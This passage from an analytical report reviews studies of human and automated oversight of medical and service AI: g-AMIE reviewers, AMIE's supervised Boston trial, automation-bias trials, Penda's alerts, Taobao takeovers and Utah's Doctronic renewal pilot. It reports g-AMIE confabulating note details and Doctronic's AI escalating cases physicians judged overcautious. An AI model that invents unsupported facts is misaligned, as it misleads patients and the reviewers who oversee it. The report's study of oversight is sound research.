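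Its plans were weaker, though by the same model's count they still covered more of the next steps in the answer key (38.5% on average) than those of the physicians (32.9%) or the NPs and PAs (34.1%). A plan can be sound without every listed step, but the raters also often found tests and treatments missing. They rarely saw an unnecessary escalation to a video or in-person visit, but several times a necessary one was missing. As in the NOHARM benchmark, many of the problems were omissions, which a reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss.

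The 93.3% acceptance rate includes messages that reviewers had rewritten. In 55% of cases, reviewers saw no clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's message. They thought half of its plans needed a clinically significant change.

### How much physician time does review save?

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. Reviewers asked for a follow-up in 6.7% of cases. If each of those led to another full consultation, the time saved would fall to about 33%.

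Vedadi and colleagues took the two times from different experiments, and physicians in the earlier one had to type everything they would normally say, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

Even with the full 40%, a clinic whose physicians review everything could serve only about two-thirds more patients.

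In later interviews, seven of the reviewers said editing was mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and whoever handles the billing at the same time. Besides approving a message or asking for a follow-up, they wanted options such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance. Even so, reviewers rated the experience of overseeing g-AMIE as fair or better in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for overseeing the NPs and PAs and 65% for overseeing the physicians.

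### Did the reviewers improve the advice?

Raters found that the reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases. The edits did not improve it in the other 56 (the 93.3% in the table, which matches the acceptance rate by coincidence). In 13 of those 56, or 21.7% of all cases, they made the diagnosis worse.

If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the evidence that reviewers did harm is only suggestive. The evidence that they added much to the diagnosis is even weaker, because the raters found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after editing.

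Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. One is regression towards the mean. A draft with a very good rating has little room to improve, but noise in the second rating can easily lower it. This fits the finding that edits tended to improve the human clinicians' diagnoses, which started from a lower level. The reviewers also had no training in the task, and they sometimes edited for reasons the raters did not share. For instance, they often shortened g-AMIE's notes by cutting its justification for the diagnoses. A busy colleague might appreciate the shorter note, but a rater with an answer key might notice only the omission.

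The edits improved follow-up recommendations but worsened the choice of tests. Judging from the transcripts and notes, reviewers also seem to have consistently corrected g-AMIE's confabulations, which are statements in the note that the conversation did not support. Some of these errors could have mattered. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

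For the woman with the coffee-ground vomit, g-AMIE's draft recommended an urgent endoscopy and a drug to reduce stomach acid. The reviewer added that this advice assumed her symptoms were stable, and that she should go to hospital if the vomiting returned before anyone had examined her. The reviewer did not add the drug's name or dose, which the plans from the other two consultations included. The case also shows a weakness of asynchronous review, because g-AMIE had ended the chat by telling a patient who might be bleeding internally that instructions would arrive by email.

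Raters judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in half of the g-AMIE cases. The rate was lower for the human clinicians' cases, at 40.0% for one group and 28.3% for the other. In 43.3% of the g-AMIE cases, raters thought the reviewer had either changed a message that should have been sent as it was or failed to make a needed change. In the other 6.7%, they thought there was too little information to send any advice (an appendix reports only one such case). These ratings do not mean that half of the patients would have received dangerous advice.

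The raters' other answers suggest that they considered many of these faults minor. They also graded the whole process, from the conversation to the final decision, and rated 80% of the g-AMIE cases fair or better. The scale defines those grades as requiring a correct decision by the reviewer, so in at least 30% of cases the raters accepted a decision when grading the whole process but rejected it on the other question. The 50% figure depends a good deal on how strict that question was.

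The overall grades also allow a rough estimate of how often reviewers corrected serious errors. "Fair" means that the reviewer corrected a clinically significant error. "Poor" means that the reviewer left such an error uncorrected or made the wrong decision about the case. Raters gave 68.3% of the g-AMIE cases a favourable grade, which evidently means good or excellent, and 20% a grade of poor or very poor, which leaves 11.7% as fair. By this estimate, reviewers corrected the errors in seven of the 19 cases that had significant ones, or 37%.

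The 37% correction rate is far below the 80% assumed in the earlier examples. With a review cost of $20 and a loss of $5,000, it would raise the threshold for referral from a 0.5% chance of harm to about 1.1%. The estimate comes from 19 cases, each with a single rater, and the raters clearly did not follow the scale strictly, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Still, the result shows that the 80% assumption needs testing, and the wider research on automation bias gives other reasons to doubt it. The 13 worsened diagnoses are also a reason not to assume that reviewers never make a sound answer worse.

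In Google's summary of the study, Stutz and Harris report the longer notes, the mental effort and the limits of the simulation, but they leave out that edits rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. They write that g-AMIE led to appropriate decisions more often than the clinicians did, without mentioning that the rate was only 50%. Someone who read only the summary would think the human review worked better than it did.

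Vedadi and colleagues all work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which funded the study. They warn against reading the results as a contest that g-AMIE won. The clinicians had no training in text consultations or in withholding advice, and the workflow was built around an AI. Actors played the patients, and the 60 cases are not a representative sample of a clinic's work. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound for what such a system could achieve with trained reviewers. Training may improve the reviewers' work, but a better model would also leave them fewer errors to correct and more good drafts that their edits could make worse.

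### The Boston clinic

The second study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested AMIE on real patients who had booked an urgent care appointment at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient chatted with a version of AMIE that ran on Gemini 2.5. The patient's clinician was to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit.

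This version of AMIE did not have g-AMIE's guardrail. At the end of the chat, it told patients which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, which next steps their clinician might want to discuss. It presented these as suggestions, but patients read them before any physician had approved them. To protect patients, a physician watched the whole chat through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off.

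Brodeur and colleagues call this physician the "AI supervisor". The term here means a human who supervises an AI, the opposite of a supervisory agent. Seven board-certified internists took turns in the role. They had instructions to stop the chat if any of four things happened:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm herself or someone else.
- The conversation with the AI caused the patient significant emotional distress.
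- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to end the session.

After each chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient on the same video call to answer questions and correct any errors. The researchers paused after the first ten patients to check that the supervision worked, and made no changes.

Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 completed it. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. The other two turned out to have concerns that the study excluded, one about pregnancy and one about mental health.

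The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats. On three occasions, though, they said something to the patient during the chat or at its end:

| What the supervisor did | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have | AMIE had apparently not settled the question |
| Explained when the patient should seek emergency care | AMIE's guidance was apparently missing or unclear |
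| Corrected the date of an operation | AMIE had placed a past operation in the future |

Only the third was plainly a false statement. The other two look like omissions, and the advice on emergency care closely resembles what the reviewer added for the woman with stomach pain. Brodeur and colleagues describe the remarks so briefly that it is hard to say how serious the gaps were. But the physicians clearly had something to add, even though there were "no safety stops".

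The risk could also be above zero even though there were no stops, since a rate of a few stops per hundred could easily produce none in a sample of this size. The patients were at fairly low risk too. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. No patient needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not show whether AMIE would have recognised one who did. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which probably discouraged them from arguing with the chatbot or testing its limits.

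Eight weeks after the visit, three internists determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's top suggestion matched it in 56% of the 98 cases analysed, one of its top three matched in 75%, and its full list included it in 90%. The 56% is well below g-AMIE's 81.7%, but the two figures come from different models, patients and grading methods, so they don't show how much less accurate AMIE is with real patients than with actors.

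Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its management plans about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had more information, including the medical record, the patient in person or on video, and in many cases AMIE's transcript. The researchers used AMIE's plans only for this comparison, not for patient care.

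The handover to the clinicians went less smoothly. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. One cause was that AMIE had no link to the clinic's record system, so staff had to email the transcripts. In the other 44 surveys, clinicians found the material helpful in 75% of cases and somewhat harmful in one case. If a firm emails flagged cases to its lawyers, the lawyers might also not read them in time to protect anyone.

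The supervisor watched the whole chat, held a debrief and sometimes helped the patient set up screen sharing, and the patient still saw another clinician afterwards. This takes far too much clinician time for routine use, but Brodeur and colleagues intended it as a safeguard for an early trial. Five of the supervisors said in interviews afterwards that they had mostly observed. They thought AMIE was about as good as a resident, but worried that it might misjudge urgent cases or encourage anxious patients, and that patients and clinicians might rely on it too much.

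The study took place at one clinic and had no control group. Alphabet funded it, and many of the researchers work for Google. Some of the physicians who rated AMIE's conversations had also supervised conversations, but none rated one they had watched.

### Could an AI have chosen the cases?

A physician saw every case in both the Boston study and the simulation, so neither study tested whether it is safe for physicians to see only the cases an AI flags.

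In the Boston data, AMIE's confidence was not associated with better accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues used another Gemini model to extract from AMIE's reasoning the probability it gave each diagnosis at each turn. AMIE became more confident as a conversation went on, whether or not its final list was right. A supervisory agent that selected cases in the obvious way, by referring only those in which AMIE was unsure, might therefore have done little better than one that chose at random. The analysis was exploratory and covered fewer than 100 patients, but its results are consistent with the research on overconfident LLMs.

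Sorting patients by the reason they give for the visit would also have missed the two who had excluded concerns. Both had booked for something else, and what they really wanted to discuss came out only in the chat, so a selecting agent would have to keep reading after the first message. It would also have had to find the three conversations in which a supervisor stepped in. At least one contained a false statement that a program could have caught by checking a date. In the other two, the agent would have had to notice that something was missing.

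In the simulation, physicians did not agree on which cases needed correcting, so there is no firm standard for judging an agent's choices. Reviewers thought that 45% of g-AMIE's messages might need a clinically significant edit, but raters rejected how the reviewers handled the message in nearly as many cases. An agent trained to predict the reviewers' edits would also learn to make the ones that worsened diagnoses.

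Both teams could have tested how well an agent selects cases to refer, at little extra cost and with no added risk to patients. The agent could have marked the cases it would have referred while physicians still saw every case. The researchers could then have counted the serious errors among the unmarked cases.

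## Do professionals catch the errors that are passed to them?

Professionals do not reliably catch the errors passed to them. Reviewers in the g-AMIE simulation corrected only a little over a third of the serious errors in the cases they read, by a rough estimate. Reviewers can miss errors because they trust the draft, because false alarms have worn them down, or because real problems are so rare that they have stopped looking. They can also reject good advice. Nearly all the evidence on these failures comes from medicine, and none of the studies below tested lawyers or compliance staff.

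### Trusting a wrong draft

Researchers can measure automation bias fairly easily by planting errors and seeing how much worse people perform. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, did this with 44 physicians. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received sound recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

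Physicians given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3% and were right in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases. If the planted errors did not affect the other three, physicians were right in only about 62% of the flawed cases. All of the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so such training is evidently not enough to ensure that they catch errors.

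The trial had no group without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from misplaced trust. Even a physician who noticed a planted error and ignored it did not get the help that a sound recommendation would have given her.

The physicians also had no warning that a particular recommendation might be wrong, whereas a reviewer who opens a flagged case has been warned and should be more suspicious. The trial is therefore more relevant to cases where a supervisory agent misses an error or flags the wrong sentence.

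### Warnings that clinicians read but don't follow

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an LLM tool called AI Consult to warn its clinicians of possible mistakes. It monitors clinicians rather than another model, but it raises the same question of whether professionals act on a machine's warnings. As a clinician fills in a patient's electronic record, GPT-4o processes it in the background and returns a green, yellow or red rating. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red triggers a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The output also includes a reason for the rating and suggestions for what to do.

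Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. GPT-4.1's ratings showed larger reductions (19% and 22%), so using only an LLM to grade the study would have made the tool look better. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

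Penda had to adjust the tool repeatedly to avoid alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings because they get too many. The version it introduced in 2024 gave feedback only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then made the checks automatic, but the new version raised too many red alerts in testing. Acknowledging one pop-up could trigger another check and another pop-up until engineers fixed the fault. The model also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed that standard because clinicians would have had to change their note-taking too much to meet it, but it kept the red alerts for missing vital signs.

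The timing of the warnings mattered too. Penda first ran the checks only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The tool now runs whenever a clinician finishes an important field in the record.

The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% early in the study to 35% later. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid an alert.

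In a later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from Penda's clinics and how clinicians responded to them. The experts rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of those decisions followed the advice fully, so at least 521 did not.

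These figures are consistent with alert fatigue but do not prove it, because the trial did not report whether clinicians responded less as they received more alerts. The experts judged only 4.2% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate, so bad advice was not the main cause. But correct advice can still seem not worth acting on in an 11-minute consultation, and a clinician who gets a lot of it may stop reading it closely.

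The trial showed no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment changes the direction of the result probably because the two groups' patients came from very different mixes of clinics. Clinicians with the tool kept better records and were more likely to write down an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Detecting a modest improvement in patients' health would take a trial of more than 100,000 people, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

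An effect too small for the trial to detect can still matter to a patient. In a report from Michigan Public (2026), a Penda clinician named Njeri says that without the tool's warning, she would have sent one child home. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

A reviewer of chatbot drafts might follow flags more often than Penda's clinicians did, because she would be correcting a machine, while they had to admit their own mistakes, perhaps in front of the patient. But she would also find it harder to recognise a wrong flag, because she would know less about the patient than someone who had just examined him.

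### When real problems are rare

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, has the weakest evidence of the three. The Pakistani and Kenyan studies cannot measure it because problems were common in both. The researchers in Pakistan planted errors in half of one group's recommendations, and in Kenya AI Consult raised a red alert in more than a third of visits.

A good service would give reviewers far fewer real problems to find. Suppose again that 1% of conversations contain a serious problem and that each review takes six minutes. A reviewer who read everything would encounter a serious problem about once every ten hours. If the supervisory agent from the earlier example chose her cases, she would encounter one about every 40 minutes, so the agent would help her stay attentive as well as save her time. But a colleague who read a random sample of the unflagged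 conversations, to find out what the agent misses, would encounter one only about every 94 hours. That is more than two working weeks of reading, and it is hard to believe that anyone would stay equally careful throughout.

The supervisors in the Boston clinic study came closer to these conditions. They spoke up only three times in 100 chats. That was enough to show that their attention had not lapsed altogether, but each watched only about 14 chats, probably too few for boredom to set in.

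Wu and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot keep up case-by-case oversight of AI at high volume, for both mental and practical reasons. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes how this oversight may fail in health insurance. Staff concentrate on the complex claims, check the lower-risk ones for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a time. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor, and gives no measurements.

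### Leaving out good advice

Wu and colleagues showed that physicians can also rely on an LLM too little, in a randomized study that used the NOHARM cases. They collected 606 responses from 101 US generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases, physicians could use only conventional resources, such as internet search and reference works without AI; for two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4; and for two, they could use anything they liked, including commercial clinical AI. Because each physician worked under all three conditions, in varying order, differences in skill between physicians are unlikely to explain the results.

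Physicians scored modestly higher with either kind of AI access than without it, but they still scored below frontier models working alone. One reason is that many hardly used the AI. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent GPT-5.4 any messages. Those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a better score.

The physicians also left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. Evidently, each had included useful things that the other missed.

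Some of this gap may reflect what the physicians wrote down rather than their judgement. Complete plans score higher, and the same strict LLM grader scored both the physicians and the models. Wu and colleagues suggest that physicians may not have seen counselling and follow-up as part of their job in this task, although both were in the instructions. Adding every suggestion is also easier on paper than in a clinic, where each test costs money. The specialists who rated the actions considered only medical harm to the patient.

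*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, discusses studies in which an AI alone outperforms people who have access to the same AI. It cautions that these studies do not cover the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Still, the results make it harder to assume that a reviewer who overrules the AI improves the answer.

A reviewer starts from a draft that already contains the machine's suggestions, so if she relies on them too little, she would mostly err by deleting or replacing correct ones. This may have happened when physicians' edits made some of g-AMIE's diagnoses worse. If most drafts are sound, even a small rate of such mistakes can outweigh the errors she corrects, as in the earlier calculation of the referral threshold.

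This is a reason to send the professional fewer and riskier cases, not to take away her right to overrule the draft. It would make little sense to hold her responsible for an answer she could not change. But before she releases an edited answer, the screen could list what her edits remove, such as an urgent referral or a filing deadline.

### When a worker takes over from a chatbot

The physician studies each test a single step. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a longer chain, in which an algorithm flagged live chats and a worker took over. It covers 680,676 customer service chats involving 647 workers at Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an LLM agent that handled standard requests, while they continued to answer other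 customers themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent. A monitoring algorithm passed the agent's chats that were at risk of failure to the supervising worker, who could also step in on her own initiative.

Chats about standard requests became about 15% shorter, with no clear change in how often customers came back about the same issue within a week. But customers' average rating fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues then grouped the 11,069 chats started by the agent according to who or what prompted a takeover, and compared each chat with a similar one that a worker had handled alone.

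| What prompted the takeover | Chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: request beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm: customer frustrated or doubtful | 954 | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker's own judgement | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
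| No takeover | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

(Wang and colleagues report the differences in length on a logarithmic scale and read them directly as percentages, which overstates the time saved without a takeover as 64.6%. The table gives the converted figures.)

Workers could rescue a chat that had exceeded the agent's abilities, though this took extra time. They did much worse once the customer was frustrated, but part of this difference is probably an artefact. Angry customers presumably give low ratings whoever serves them, and Wang and colleagues could match chats on characteristics of the customer, the worker and the chat, but not on whether a customer would have become angry with a human too.

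Workers also seem to have made less effort in these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 when the request was beyond the agent's abilities, and they did less to seek information and propose solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers they thought they could no longer satisfy. Frustration flags came late in the conversation, while workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier and got better results. Workers may also have tried less in all the agent's chats because the quality bonus apparently applied only to chats they handled themselves.

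The experiment measured satisfaction and repeat contacts, not whether the answers were correct. Shoppers can tell whether they got a refund, but a client given the wrong filing deadline may be satisfied with the answer until the real deadline has passed. Taobao's workers also followed standard scripts, which leave less room for judgement than legal or medical work does. They took over while the customer was waiting, whereas in asynchronous review the professional acts before any advice goes out. The finding about timing should still apply, because a reviewer has less chance to correct a mistake after the client has acted on it. Penda learned much the same when its warnings came after the clinician had already spoken to the patient.

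### Is the human in the loop only a reassurance?

A "human in the loop" is a person who must review an AI's output before it takes effect. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that this arrangement works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. They write that clinicians lack the time to question an algorithm and often defer to it even when other information contradicts it. They also doubt that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will notice harms to particular groups of patients. They consider it unrealistic, and possibly dangerous, to rely on a reviewer always being available in poorer countries, where clinicians have very large numbers of patients.

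*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) explains why a clinician might accept advice she disagrees with. In its example, a doctor sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious of cancer. If she accepts the rating, the patient may have unnecessary treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, reassure the patient, and risk liability if the AI turns out to be right. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II also thinks current oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

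The critics are right that a professional's approval does not prove that she checked anything. In the Pakistani trial, physicians accepted wrong advice, or at least did worse because of it, even though they knew it came from a chatbot and had been trained to question it. But "symbolic" is too strong as a general description. Penda's clinicians acted at least partly on 77% of the red alerts that the experts reviewed, and Alibaba's workers brought one large group of failing chats back to the usual standard. None of these studies tested the claim about harms to particular groups, and a firm that measured only average results could easily overlook such harms.

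Abulibdeh and colleagues want the AI to be one input to a clinical discussion, affected communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and deploy those systems to bear more of the liability. Others would keep the individual reviewer and improve her working conditions. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, names four requirements. Duke Health's summary lists them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene.

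### Remedies, tested and untested

Showing reviewers evidence of a draft's reliability is the remedy that has been tested most directly. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from the judgements of three LLMs from different model families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

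This is close to what a supervisory agent does, and the result is encouraging. But physicians saw the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The ratings gave a number and a colour without identifying the faulty passage or the rule it broke. A fuller explanation might help more, though AI Consult's red alerts came with a reason and a suggested action, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them.

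A reviewer could also record her own judgement before she sees the draft. NOHARM gives some reason to expect this to work, because the physicians' ideas combined with GPT-5.4's were better than either alone. None of the trials above tested it, and it would use up much of the time that a draft saves. A firm might reserve it for the highest-stakes cases, or ask only for a one-line answer. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, cite earlier research which found that interrupting people helps only if it makes them think rather than click out of habit. They warn that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and superficial consent, and Penda's compulsory pop-up also showed that a click guarantees little.

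Planted errors could help reviewers stay alert. If a firm hid one known error among every 20 conversations in the random sample, a reviewer reading that sample would have an error to find about every two hours instead of every 94. The two trials with planted errors used them to measure physicians' performance, so their use for keeping reviewers alert is untested. The firm would need to keep every planted error from reaching a client. It should also vary the errors, since reviewers might learn to recognise the planted ones and still miss real ones.

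No trial here limited caseloads either. The closest evidence is a side effect at Alibaba, where workers typically had three chats open at once. Those who supervised the agent switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. Less divided attention seems to have helped slightly.

Professionals' authority and time to refuse are also untested, and developers say little about them in public. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and documents about AI agents. Forty clearly described how an agent accessed tools, but only six clearly described the points at which someone could stop it, and only four clearly described an independent check on the result. They chose sources rich in technical detail, so these descriptions may well be rarer in the wider literature. Their audit does not show what companies do privately.

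Knight reports that Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each case individually and exercise independent judgement before a health plan denies care as medically unnecessary. This should rule out approving such denials in batches, but it does not by itself give the director time to read the file or make disagreeing with the AI as easy as agreeing. In the thyroid example, the doctor has to give a reason only if she disagrees. A firm could ask its reviewers for a one-line reason whether they accept or reject a draft, so that they no longer finish sooner by agreeing.

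## Where is AI supervision used in law, finance and medicine?

By late 2026, companies were selling or running AI supervision in all three professions, but most public figures on how well it works came from those companies. The main exception is a pilot in Utah, where an AI renews prescriptions and the state has published how often physicians agreed with it. The table compares that pilot with four commercial systems and one proposal.

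| System | Status | What it monitors | What triggers a referral | Who decides | Share a professional sees | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic in Utah | State pilot | Requests to renew prescriptions | Conflicting records, complications, a request from the patient or pharmacist | A physician | All at first, later the escalated cases and a sample | Partly, by the state |
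| Grow Therapy's AI coach | In use | Therapy clients' messages | Signs of serious risk | The client's therapist | Not stated | None, mostly company authors |
| Authenticx | On sale | AI agents' conversations with patients and insurance members | Errors, safety signals, compliance gaps | Apparently the customer's staff | Not stated | Company claims only |
| Norm Ai's Supervisory AI | On sale | Chatbots, internal assistants, other AI agents | Possible rule breaches, client complaints | Compliance staff | Not stated | Company claims only |
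| Norm Law | In business | Legal work by AI agents | Decisions that need judgement | The firm's lawyers | Not stated | Company claims only |
| AI ethics counsel | Proposal | The work of lawyers and AI agents in a firm | A possible breach or missed step | The lawyer on the case | Not applicable | Untested |

### An AI that renews prescriptions

In October 2025, Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against Doctronic, a health technology company, for a year so that it could use AI to renew prescriptions. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, sets out the procedure. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts, an electronic network for prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks her how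 well the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

A case goes to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may be having complications from the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also escalate it. The agreement also provides for an LLM judge to review every interaction, which is the part that most resembles a supervisory agent. The system that interviews the patient applies most of the other triggers, so the primary model largely determines when its own cases are escalated.

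In the first phase, physicians reviewed every request, including those the AI would have approved alone. Utah could therefore compare the AI's choices with theirs, which Google's two studies of AMIE did not do. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 100 requests, that gives:

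| | Physician content to renew | Physician needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

On these figures, the AI escalated about 75% of the requests that needed a physician (its sensitivity) and did not escalate about 88% of the rest (its specificity). Of the requests it escalated, 69% needed a physician (its positive predictive value). That is far above the 15% in the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, mainly because a quarter of all the requests here needed a physician.

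These numbers are useful, but they measure agreement rather than safety. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a bad kidney test, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as a success. The physicians also presumably knew what the AI had recommended, so automation bias may have raised the 91%.

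The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to the health record from a patient's usual clinic. It weighed the benefits of access against the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription, which is often incomplete too. That comparison is fair for judging whether the AI is worse than current practice, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to notice what the AI failed to ask.

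Most of the disagreements seem to have been minor. Doctronic rated the disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. An outside red team, which tests a system by attacking it, found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

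Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The state's lower figure of 91% is the better guide to this pilot, because Doctronic's co-founders co-wrote the urgent care study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription.

### How the physicians step back

Utah's pilots begin with a physician checking every prescription before it goes out and end with a physician checking a sample afterwards.

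| Pilot | Checked before release | Checked after release | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original terms) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month |

Legion Health, which also offers renewals, must show that physicians agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. Doctronic's protocol lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gives no figure. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall well short of Legion's thresholds if both companies count agreement the same way.

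Doctronic's terms have become stricter since the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the state must approve the move. If the groups match the nine classes in the original list of medicines, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before release instead of 250. This is a clear improvement, because a good record with reflux tablets is weak evidence of performance with blood thinners.

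Even so, 250 checks can miss a rare danger. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the 250 was dangerous (0.998²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). After those checks, the physician would see a dangerous renewal only if the AI escalated it or it was in a sample, and by then the patient might already have taken the drug.

The five-month figures allow a rough estimate for the final phase. If the AI still escalated 28 of every 100 requests, and physicians sampled 5–10% of the other 72, they would see about 32 to 35 in all, which would save roughly two-thirds of the reading. But of the 6.5 renewals on which a physician would have wanted more information, about six would go out without a physician seeing them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the six matter clinically, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

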